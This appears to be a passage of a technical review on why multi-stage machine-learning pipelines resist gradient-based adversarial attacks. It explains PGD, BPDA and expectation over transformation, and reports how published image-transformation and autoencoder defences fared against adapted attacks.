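# Why Multi-Stage Pipelines Resist Gradient-Based Adversarial Examples, and Whether the Resistance Is Real

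## Gradient attacks and the ways a pipeline interrupts them

An adversarial example is an input changed, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning system give a wrong output. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the standard case, in which an image network recognises a tiger cat in a photograph but labels the photograph a bus after an attacker shifts the pixel values slightly in a particular pattern. People often cannot see the difference. To find the pattern, most attackers use the gradient of the network's error, which is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope shows which way to move its number to increase the error.

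Many working systems are multi-stage pipelines, in which each component's output is the next one's input. A malware scanner may extract thousands of properties from a file before any model runs, and a driving system may pass camera images through a detector, a tracker and a planner. Some components may be ordinary code with no usable gradient. Gradient attacks often fail against these systems. Either the pipeline gives the right answer on every input the attacker could submit, or inputs that fool it exist but the gradient calculation cannot reach them, and the failure alone does not show which is true.

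### Budgets, attackers and projected gradient descent

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as a changed image x′ that is close to the original x under some measure of distance, but to which the classifier gives a label other than the true one. The largest distance the attacker may use is the perturbation budget, written ε. Most image research measures this distance with the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the budget limits the change to any single pixel, so ε = 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 lets the attacker change every pixel by about 8 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. Under the ℓ2 norm, it limits the straight-line length of the whole change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many. A claim of robustness means little without a budget, since an attacker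 with no limit can replace the photograph with a different one.

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture, its weights and any defence in front of them. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker knows their distribution but not which ones it will make. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. Brendel and colleagues distinguish attackers who see a score for every label from those who see only the final decision, and argue that deployed systems usually reveal only the final decision.

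The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give it in essentially this form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, starting from the original or from a random point within the budget. The letter θ stands for the network's weights, which stay fixed, and y for the true label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from y, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive, negative or zero, so every pixel with a nonzero slope moves by the same amount α, the step size. Π is the projection: it returns any pixel that has left the budget to the nearest permitted value. Take a pixel that starts at 0.500, with α = 0.01, ε = 0.031 and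 a slope that stays positive. It goes to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530. The fourth step would carry it to 0.540, and the projection puts it back at 0.531. (The attack climbs the loss. The word "descent" survives because climbing L is the same as descending −L.)

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, which is a large part of why PGD became the usual benchmark. But they tested ordinary differentiable networks on small images, so their conjecture doesn't cover systems whose gradient is zero or meaningless.

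PGD also takes little computation. Software calculates the gradient by automatic differentiation, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes as applying the chain rule to each elementary operation a program executes. The alternative, finite differences, is to change one input slightly and rerun the program to measure how the output changes. For a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit, that takes at least 785 runs per attack step, while one backward pass through the network gives all 784 slopes.

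Gradient attacks are unusually well suited to end-to-end image classifiers. A single differentiable network maps raw pixels to a label, so one backward pass gives the direction of attack. The attacker can also change each pixel independently and still have an image. This helps explain why research has concentrated on these classifiers. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) cites a count of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning over six years, of which roughly 40 dealt with malware. Gradient-based optimisation is still the typical way to produce adversarial examples (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024, *AttackBench*).

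### The gradient of a pipeline

Now take a pipeline of three stages, f3(f2(f1(x))). Call the intermediate results u = f1(x) and v = f2(u), and the final scores s = f3(v). Each stage has a Jacobian, a table that holds the slope of every output of the stage with respect to every one of its inputs. The chain rule gives the gradient at the raw input as a product:

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂s · J₃ · J₂ · J₁

The gradient of a deep network is already a product of this kind, often with dozens of factors, so having several stages does not in itself block a gradient attack. Athalye and colleagues point out that when a defender puts a smooth, differentiable preprocessor in front of a classifier, differentiating through both together is often enough to defeat the defense. A single bad factor can ruin the gradient, though, because it multiplies all the others.

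A system with a single number x as its input shows how a pipeline can interrupt a gradient attack. The first stage rounds x to one decimal place, giving u. The rest computes the score 3u − 1.62 and accepts the input if the score is above zero. At x = 0.53, u is 0.5 and the score is −0.12, so the system rejects. An attacker who wants acceptance can change x by at most 0.031. The slope of the score is 3 and the slope of rounding is 0, so the gradient with respect to x is their product, 0. PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, so it never moves from its starting point at x. Yet x = 0.56 is within the budget, rounds to 0.6 and scores 0.18, so the system accepts it.

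### Five interruptions

Rounding is one of many stages with zero or undefined slopes. Ranks in a sorted list do not change until two values swap places. A rule that rejects any file with more than ten macros has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, where its slope is undefined. A search for the best-scoring transcript returns the same transcript until another scores higher. Athalye and colleagues call the result shattered gradients, a term they also apply to stages that are differentiable in theory but numerically unstable. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the effect in heavily quantised networks, whose numbers are rounded to a few levels. The gradients appear to vanish, but an attacker still succeeds by working on a smooth, full-precision copy of the network.

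A zero gradient of this kind is mathematically correct. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a review of differentiable simulators, gives the example of a ball that comes to rest at the same spot on a table from any starting height within a range. The slope of its final position with respect to starting height is zero, and better software would not change that. But a gradient describes only infinitesimal changes, and a finite change within an attacker's budget can alter the output even where the gradient is zero.

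Attackers usually respond with BPDA, which runs the real stage forwards and a smooth stand-in backwards. The resulting gradient is wrong by construction, so it isn't obvious that following it should help. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* reports a relevant experiment, although it concerns fitting the stiffness of springs, not attacks. The solver stopped after a fixed number of passes, and the experiment compared the exact gradient of that unfinished computation with one that assumed the solver had converged. At two passes, the median cosine between them was 0.51, an angle of about 60 degrees, yet neither gave reliably better fits over forty trials. When the target came from a fully converged solver, however, the exact gradient gave the better fit in every trial at up to four passes. A badly wrong gradient can therefore be good enough, depending on the problem.

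A random stage breaks the product in another way. Suppose the system randomly resizes or shifts each image before classifying it. Every factor in the product exists, but the gradient applies to only one draw, and the system makes a new draw when the attacker submits the image. If two equally likely draws give slopes of +3 and −1 for some pixel, an attacker who samples once moves that pixel the wrong way half the time. The attacker should instead follow the average slope, +1. Computing that average is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Brendel and colleagues note that randomness also hampers attackers who have no gradient and estimate slopes from scores, since it adds noise to every measurement. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) runs into both problems when it compares defences by their gradients, because its method cannot handle JPEG compression and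 becomes unstable on random pipelines.

Long repetition is harder to notice, because every step may be smooth and fully known. If the same stage runs a hundred times, its Jacobian enters the product a hundred times. If each step scales the signal by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it is left after 100 steps, while at 1.1 per step it grows to about 13,800 times its starting size. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) analyses these vanishing and exploding gradients. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence, and engineers differentiate it by unrolling it into a very deep network. In the linear case, signals from the distant past vanish whenever the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix (the most it scales any vector without turning it) is below 1 in absolute value, and they can explode only if it is above 1. Squashing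 functions between steps move this threshold. With the sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds ¼, the largest eigenvalue has to exceed 4 before signals can explode.

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so shrinking the whole gradient evenly does no harm until it becomes too small to represent. Over 1,000 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step compounds to a number that ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, and a factor of 1.1 compounds to one too large to represent. Uneven shrinking does damage much earlier, because the slopes that matter can become negligible next to the ones that don't.

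Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) argue in *Gradients are Not All You Need* that a gradient through a loop can be exactly correct and still useless. They illustrate this with a wide bowl that has fine ripples on its surface, 0.1 sin(xw/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1, where w sets how tightly the ripples are packed. With w at 100, the ripples have slopes of up to about 3.2, while the bowl at x = 5 has a slope of 0.1. The exact gradient therefore depends almost entirely on the nearest ripple, so it is a poor guide to the bottom of the bowl. Chaotic loops produce surfaces like this because tiny changes at the start grow at every step.

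Metz and colleagues also trained a simulated walking robot using gradients carried back through 400 simulation steps, but found no useful way of walking despite an extensive search over settings. Cutting the gradient off after a limited number of steps worked only for a narrow range of lengths, and a method that never differentiates the simulator easily beat all their gradient-based attempts. A gradient estimated from trial runs alone can have less variance than the exact derivative in such cases. They were training controllers, not attacking classifiers, but the gradient through a pipeline is the same kind of product of Jacobians, so switching to a method without gradients may help an attacker even when the gradient is available.

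Monitoring for exploding gradients may not catch the problem, either. In another spring experiment in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, the gradients computed in single and double precision had a cosine similarity of only 0.79 after eighty steps and 0.48 after 320. Neither gradient was unusual in size, and the losses at eighty steps differed by about two parts in ten thousand.

An exploding gradient means that the system is extremely sensitive to its input, the opposite of robust. But a vanishing gradient can reflect real insensitivity, because a loop that settles into the same final state from every nearby start ignores small changes. Even then, a somewhat larger change can carry the input across a boundary to a different final state, and Pascanu and colleagues argue that crossing such a boundary is enough to make the gradient explode.

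Sometimes a factor is usable, but the attacker doesn't have it. A camera maker's image processing may be proprietary, and a hosted model may return only labels. An attacker who cannot inspect J₂ cannot multiply by it. This is normal for some targets. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) observes that outsiders have neither the gradients of a deployed network-intrusion detector nor permission to query it, and cites Apruzzese and colleagues as saying that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade one. Secrecy makes an attack harder, but the inputs that fool the pipeline still exist. An attacker may look for them by training a differentiable imitation, called a surrogate, or by learning from repeated queries.

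The last interruption occurs when the attacker has to turn a feature vector back into a real object. Many systems compute a feature vector from a file, a program or a network trace and give only that vector to the model. An attacker can follow the model's gradient to a better vector and then find that no working program has those features. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem, and they distinguish the feature space, which contains the vectors, from the problem space, which contains the objects. A real object has to satisfy constraints that a vector does not. The attacker must be able to make the change, the program must still do its job, it should look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change has to survive routine processing such as dead-code removal.

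Meeting those constraints alters other features too. To add one call to a system function, the attacker may also need valid parameters and imported libraries, which can change the feature vector further. If x is the original vector and δ is the change the attacker wanted, the real object has features x + δ + η, where η collects the side effects. Since η does not follow a gradient, it may help or spoil the attack. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack in feature space is necessary for one in problem space, and that it is sufficient if the attacker can also realise every permitted feature change in a real object. Images meet this condition with almost no extra work, but software generally does not meet it.

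Unlike hiding a stage or making its gradient zero, which leave every fooling input in place, requiring a working program may remove some of them, because an attacker can't use a feature vector that no program produces. Part of a feature-based system's resistance could therefore be real, and only attacks that build actual programs can show how much.

### Three claims that sound alike

When a gradient attack fails, people draw one of three conclusions. The weakest is that the attacker cannot compute a useful gradient. A stronger one is that no known attack succeeds. The strongest, and the only one that amounts to robustness, is that no adversarial example exists within the budget. Mądry and colleagues express this in terms of the loss, which has to stay small for every permitted perturbation, whether or not anyone knows how to find the worst one.

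The rounding system shows that the weakest claim provides little evidence of robustness. The gradient is zero at both x = 0.53 and x = 0.51, but an adversarial example exists at 0.53. The system is robust at 0.51 because the same budget reaches only 0.541, which still rounds to 0.5.

Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, separated the first two claims experimentally. They attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without access to their gradients. They trained a substitute model on 800 queries to each, and adversarial examples from the substitute fooled the hosted models 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. Withholding gradients therefore didn't prevent the attack, but the perturbations were large, at 0.3 on the pixel scale, so the exact rates are little guide to how well subtler changes would work.

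A model can have adversarial examples that no known attack finds. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a model's adversarial risk as its average loss on the worst permitted version of each input. Researchers usually cannot compute this, so they measure the loss under one particular attack, which can only be equal or lower. Uesato and colleagues call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack, and it can be very large. One denoising defence for photographs kept 75% accuracy under the evaluation it was published with and 0% under their stronger attack, with changes limited to 2 brightness levels out of 255. However many attacks a defence survives, one successful attack can still refute it. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, compare this to software testing,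 which finds known kinds of bug but cannot certify that none remain.

Gradient masking occurs when a system's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that do exist. Papernot and colleagues introduced the term for techniques that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example was the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored item, so its output is flat almost everywhere. They argued that hiding the directions in which a model is sensitive does not remove them, and that attackers can find them by other means. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design rather than masking that a network learns during training. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and the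 other partially.

Most of those defences were designed to protect image classifiers from attackers. Engineers mostly add rounding steps to audio codecs and trackers to car camera systems for other reasons, but these stages also interrupt the gradient. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness evaluation, still finds no single procedure that covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agent-based systems together. Each pipeline therefore needs its own adaptive attack, designed around the stage that interrupts the gradient, to measure how much of its resistance remains.

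## Image transformations placed before a classifier

The simplest pipeline puts one extra stage in front of an image classifier. In 2017 several research groups added such a stage as a defence, intending it to alter each image enough to disrupt an attacker's finely tuned perturbation but not enough to hide what the picture showed. The stage took little compute, sometimes needed no retraining, and did very well against the attacks its inventors tried. Several of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues re-examined, all from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), worked this way.

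### What the transformations do

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five transformations on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three were simple: averaging the predictions over 30 random crops, cutting each colour value to 3 bits (eight levels), and saving the image as a JPEG. The other two rebuild the picture. Total variance minimisation discards about half the pixel values at random and solves for the smoothest image that fits the rest. Image quilting replaces every small patch with a similar one from a database of a million patches cut from clean photographs, so no pixel the attacker changed reaches the classifier.

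Bit-depth reduction and the rounding inside JPEG both have zero gradient almost everywhere. In quilting, the chosen patch stays the same until another patch becomes a closer match. In most of their experiments, Guo and colleagues also picked at random among the ten closest patches.

They argued that a strong transformation should be both non-differentiable and random, and that a median filter would make a weak defence because an attacker can differentiate through it. They made the same criticism of adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. Their results seemed to support this. Against an attack called DeepFool, a combination of cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting kept 51.51% accuracy, while a network with one form of adversarial training kept 1.84%. But the attacker in these experiments knew the classifier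 and not the transformation, so the experiments can't test the more important claim that the defence holds when the attacker knows both.

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) converts each colour value into a string of bits before it reaches the network. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, where each bit is 1 if the value exceeds that bit's level. A small change to the pixel usually flips no bits, so the encoding's slope is zero. Ordinary PGD cannot run on such an input, so Buckman and colleagues wrote their own attack on the encoded values and trained the network against it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they reported that the best accuracy under strong white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%.

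*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) relies on chance alone to protect the system. Its stage resizes a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then pads it with zeros to 331, in a random position. There are 12,528 possible patterns, so a gradient computed for one draw may not work for the next. With an adversarially trained network behind it, the stage came second among 107 teams in a 2017 defence competition, while adversarial training alone came 56th. Xie and colleagues also attacked a small, fixed group of patterns together, and their strongest such attack left one network with 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on every pattern at once as "computationally impossible".

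### A stand-in for the backward pass

BPDA deals with the zero slopes. Write g for the transformation and f for the classifier, so that the system computes f(g(x)), and let u = g(x) be the transformed image. The chain rule gives

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = ∇ᵤL(f(u), y) · J_g(x)

The attacker can compute the first factor, but the second, the transformation's Jacobian, is zero for a rounding stage.

A cleaning stage has to return something that looks like its input, though, or the classifier would not recognise it. So g(x) ≈ x. This doesn't make the slopes alike at any given point. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 never moves a value by more than 0.05, yet its slope is 0 where the slope of the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is 1. Over a longer stretch the two agree: when x rises by 0.1, the rounded value also rises by 0.1, all in one jump, so its average slope is 1. BPDA puts this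 average behaviour in place of the local one and treats J_g as the identity matrix:

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x)

If the transformation is not close to the identity, the attacker picks a differentiable function h that approximates it and uses J_h(x) as the second factor. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each bit's jump with a ramp that starts to rise once the pixel passes the bit's level.

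At each step, the attacker runs the image through the real g and the real f, takes the gradient of the loss at u, multiplies it by the stand-in's Jacobian, and moves and projects the image as in PGD. The attack usually needs more steps than it would with an exact gradient, because each step is slightly wrong. It takes very little programming. The robustness research toolbox *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) supplies a wrapper that keeps a defence's forward pass and replaces its backward pass with one the attacker chooses. Engineers knew the identity version as the straight-through estimator before the attack existed.

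### A rounding stage worked through

Suppose a stage rounds each of two coordinates to the nearest 0.1, giving a and b, and the classifier outputs "positive" when 3a − 2b − 0.3 exceeds 0. The input (0.52, 0.48) rounds to (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.2, so the output is positive. An attacker who wants a negative output has to lower the score. The true gradient is (0, 0), so gradient descent does not change the input.

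BPDA treats the rounding as the identity in the backward pass and gets (3, −2), the gradient of the classifier alone. To lower the score, the attacker decreases the first coordinate and increases the second. With ε = 0.08, this gives (0.44, 0.56), which the real stage rounds to (0.4, 0.6). The score is now 1.2 − 1.2 − 0.3 = −0.3, so the attack has worked.

The attack keeps the real rounding in the forward pass because a smooth copy of the whole system, though easier to attack, can be fooled by inputs that may not fool the real system. Without rounding, the starting point scores 0.30, and a perturbation of size ε can lower the score by 5ε. The copy's score turns negative just past ε = 0.06, for example at (0.459, 0.541), and an attacker looking for the smallest change would stop there. The real system rounds that point back to (0.5, 0.5) and still classifies it as positive.

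The forward pass also determines where the attacker measures the gradient. This toy classifier has the same gradient everywhere, but a neural network's gradient varies from point to point, and the attacker needs the gradient at g(x), the image that the network receives. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding than using it only on the backward pass, and completely ineffective against PixelDefend, a defence that cleans images with a generative model.

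Rounding moves the decision boundary onto the edges of a grid, so the attacker has to move some inputs further and others less far. For the input (0.52, 0.48), the smallest successful ε rises from about 0.06 to about 0.07, because the attack has no effect until the first coordinate drops below 0.45. For (0.46, 0.50), it falls from 0.016 to 0.01, because the first coordinate is already close to 0.45.

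### Averaging over a random stage

A stage that draws a new pattern every time needs a different repair. Let t be one random draw of the transformation. The attacker wants an image that fools the system on a typical draw, and so tries to increase the average loss, E[L(f(t(x)), y)], where E is the average over all the draws. The odds of each draw do not depend on x, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from n samples:

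∇ₓE[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓL(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

This is the EOT gradient. It can be estimated from a random sample of the 12,528 patterns, which answers the objection about their number. For the earlier pixel, whose slope was +3 or −1 with equal odds, the average of ten draws has the wrong sign about 5.5% of the time, and the average of thirty about 0.3%.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced EOT to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints, since the attacker does not control the camera's position. It was not designed for attacking defences. Quilting and total variance minimisation are both random and non-differentiable, so the attacker combines EOT with a differentiable stand-in. The attacker runs the actual transformation on the forward pass for each random draw, uses the stand-in to compute gradients on the backward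 pass, and averages the gradients across draws.

### What the adapted attacks left

Athalye and colleagues used these tools to attack each defence within the kind of budget its inventors had chosen. The accuracies below are for each defence without any adversarial training its inventors had added.

| Defence | Images | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
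| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST digits | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

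The first seven rows are the defences with obfuscated gradients. Attacks fully broke all of them except Defense-GAN, which they broke only partially. Like PixelDefend, Defense-GAN rebuilds the image with a generative model. Stochastic activation pruning switches off neurons at random inside the network, and its inventors had tested it against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a statistic for spotting adversarial examples, and its inventors said they had not intended it as a defence.

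The drops are larger than they look in the table. Guo and colleagues' best transformations had kept accuracy above 60% at the smallest budget they considered, and the adapted attack reduced it to zero at that same budget. On ImageNet, Athalye and colleagues also took on the harder task of making the classifier output a specific wrong label chosen in advance. Against random resizing, they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong on all ten random draws, and accuracy still fell from 32.8% to 0.0%.

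Thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective. The combination scored about 80% against the attack used by the encoding's inventors but only 30% against BPDA, while adversarial training alone keeps 47%. The encoded network had trained against an attack too weak to find its worst-case inputs, so it did not learn to classify them correctly.

Adversarial training is a useful comparison because its network is differentiable from end to end, so gradient attacks run properly on it. They fool it about half the time, and Athalye and colleagues could not push its accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. This differentiability, which Guo and colleagues had called a weakness, makes the 47% accuracy believable. *TARO* (2026), a paper on a newer purification defence, lists three later adversarially trained networks with higher accuracy under attack, between 64.95% and 66.01%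 on CIFAR-10.

### Transformation defences after 2018

By 2020, researchers tested nearly every new defence they proposed with an adaptive attack of their own. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them using only tools already in the literature. They thought the original evaluations had failed because researchers reused attacks that had broken earlier defences without asking whether they suited the new ones.

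ME-Net is a good example because it closely resembles total variance minimisation. It hides pixels at random and reconstructs the image by finding a low-rank matrix that fits the remaining pixels. The ME-Net paper tested the defence using BPDA with the identity as a stand-in, but computed each gradient from a single random mask, and accuracy under this attack was 35%. Tramèr and colleagues averaged each gradient over 40 masks, and accuracy fell to 15%. When ME-Net was combined with adversarial training, the same change reduced accuracy from 50% to 32%, which is again worse than adversarial training alone (over 40% for that type of network).

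Part of that last 15% seems to be real. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the stage and attacked the bare classifier, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, although nobody had trained it on adversarial examples. Training on masked and rebuilt pictures had apparently made the network somewhat robust, but the stage contributed little when the system was running.

Mixup Inference blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the network's outputs. Its inventors tested it by averaging the perturbations from several attacks, which left accuracy at about 57%. Averaging perturbations from attacks that have each failed is unlikely to produce an effective one. Tramèr and colleagues instead took the gradient through the whole mixing step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence.

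EOT can also average the wrong quantity. The detector in The Odds are Odd adds noise to an image and rejects it if the classifier's scores shift suspiciously. The Odds are Odd had already tested PGD with EOT, but PGD pushes the network into unusually high confidence, which the detector caught. Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed to match the scores of an ordinary image from another class, averaging over the noise. The detection rate fell from a claimed 71.4% to zero. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and the next few years supported this conclusion.

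BPDA failed against the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a 2019 defence that applies many random transformations in random order. The inventors of BaRT trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used those imitations as stand-ins. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and compared the options at ε = 16/255:

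| Backward pass | All transformations | Differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Trained imitations | 52% | 65% |
| Identity | 36% | 41% |
| Exact gradients where they exist | 25% | 26% |

The figures are the accuracy left after the attack, so the attack was weaker with the elaborate stand-in than when it ignored the transformations. One cause is that each output pixel of the stand-in network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network cannot imitate a crop, which moves pixels much further. A poor imitation of one transformation can also spoil the gradient for the whole sequence. Readers learn very little from an evaluation that reports using "BPDA" but doesn't describe the stand-in.

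Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this kind that they could, using only differentiable transformations and tuning their settings automatically. Its accuracy was 70.79% under a standard EOT attack, but 6.34% when the attack used a better loss function and optimiser. On CIFAR-10 the same improvements lowered accuracy only from 33.83% to 29.91%, so it is hard to guess beforehand how much a standard attack overestimates robustness.

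Larger collections of transformations did not help much either. Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, studied a defence with 72 networks, each trained on images put through a different transformation. When the transformations were reversible, such as flips and shifts, attacking a single network with PGD reduced the whole group's accuracy to 32.64% on average. Groups with irreversible transformations, such as JPEG compression or blurring, kept about 50%, and adding more networks made little difference. Liao and colleagues attribute the remaining robustness to the irreversible transformations. This is doubtful because they had no way to carry a perturbation back through those stages and used only adversarial examples transferred from other models, so a weaker attack might explain the extra accuracy.

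Randomness may be the least dependable part of these defences. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated the published attacks on five randomised defences without EOT. Plain PGD fooled Guo and colleagues' defence 99.0% of the time with 1,000 gradient computations, where the original attack had used 30,000, and it fooled random resizing every time with 200. PGD takes many small steps, each with a fresh random draw, so the noise largely averages out.

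Gao and colleagues argue that adding more randomness ultimately undermines the defence. A heavily randomised stage also confuses the classifier on clean images, so engineers train the classifier on transformed images until it can handle them. Once the classifier ignores the transformation completely, the stage no longer affects the outcome and therefore provides no protection.

Gao and colleagues prove this for a model with one input. Two equally common classes produce values that follow bell curves around +1 and −1, each with a spread of 1, and the defence adds random noise with an average of 1. They measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. With a noise spread of 1 and an attack budget of 0.5, their formulas give a robustness of 86% for the untrained system, 84% after training on noisy inputs and 82% after a majority vote over many draws,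 which is the same as with no defence. Accuracy on clean inputs climbs from 71% to 76% to 84%. Multiplying robustness by accuracy gives the share of all inputs that the system classifies correctly under attack, which rises from 61% to 64% to 69%. In this example, the noise never improved that share and raised measured robustness only by shrinking the set of inputs over which it is measured.

New transformation defences still appear. *DRIFT* (2025) confirms that JPEG compression leaves 0% accuracy under BPDA with EOT on four ImageNet networks, and reports 60.19% for its own filter-based defence on one of them. *DIGN* (November 2026) filters the image and adds noise, and reports 75.81% on CIFAR-10 under an adapted BPDA attack. That would be about ten points above the adversarially trained networks in *TARO*'s list, with a smaller network. But the attack ran for 20 steps, whereas Athalye and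 colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000. It also began from a fixed start, with the noise switched off and the identity substituted for the filter. Accuracy was 75.69% under a second attack, which used only the model's scores and made up to 5,000 queries per image, averaging 20 predictions for each query.

*DIGN* treats the agreement between these two results and a third from AutoAttack, a widely used package of standard attacks, as further support for the defence. It is some support, since the attacks search in different ways, but results from Sitawarin and colleagues weaken it. AutoAttack with EOT left their own random defence with 85.46% accuracy, while an attack they designed for that defence reduced its accuracy to 6.34%.

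## Autoencoders and diffusion models that clean the input

Cropping, rounding and JPEG compression follow fixed rules. Purification instead uses a neural network that has learned what ordinary images look like and rebuilds each input to resemble one. Such a network is usually differentiable, so an attacker can in principle compute gradients through it. This calculation ranges from one backward pass through a small network to a hundred passes through a large one, and mistakes in the longer calculations have made several defences look much stronger than they are.

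### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. In the simplest version, an encoder turns the image x into a shorter list of numbers h, and a decoder turns h back into an image y:

h = σₑ(Wₑx + bₑ),  y = σ_d(W_d h + b_d)

The W's are tables of weights, the b's are offsets, and the σ's are simple nonlinear functions. Because h is shorter than x, the network can't copy every detail. It has to learn the regularities of its training images, and it tends to lose whatever doesn't fit them, which the defender hopes includes the attacker's perturbation.

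Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried this on handwritten digits. Their autoencoder compressed each image from 784 pixels to 128 numbers, then expanded it again. They trained it to turn adversarial examples back into the original digits and to leave clean digits alone. Their attack had fooled four classifiers on at least 99.6% of digits. With the autoencoder in front, the error rate on those adversarial examples fell to between 2.2% and 2.7%. Even when the autoencoder was trained on examples made for a different classifier, the error rate was at most 9.2%. An autoencoder trained with only random noise did nearly as well.

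They then attacked the autoencoder and the classifier together as a single network. The attack succeeded again, with smaller changes to the input than before. The figures below are average distortions, on a scale based on the squared change per pixel.

| Classifier | Distortion, classifier alone | Distortion, autoencoder and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 units a layer | 0.084 | 0.049 |
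| Fully connected, 200 units a layer | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Built on an autoencoder | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The pipeline was therefore 41% to 60% easier to fool on this measure than its last stage alone. Nothing in the pipeline hid the gradient. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder, which was trained independently of the classification task, added blind spots of its own. They concluded that engineers should train the whole system together, with a penalty on each layer's sensitivity to its input. This training raised the distortion to between 0.102 and 0.107, but the attack still fooled the network on every digit.

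Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, also used autoencoders to detect adversarial images. An image that the autoencoder changes a great deal is probably unlike the training data, so MagNet rejects it. On CIFAR-10, another detector compares the classifier's output on the image with its output on the rebuilt copy. Images that pass go through a "reformer", an autoencoder whose output the classifier then labels. Meng and Chen did not train any of these parts on adversarial examples, since it is hard to know in advance which attacks to train on. They claimed robustness only against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the autoencoders, and the defender picks the reformer at random from several so that the attacker does not know which one is in use.

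An attacker can train autoencoders too. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 of their own, all different from the defender's 16, and looked for one image that would beat the whole collection:

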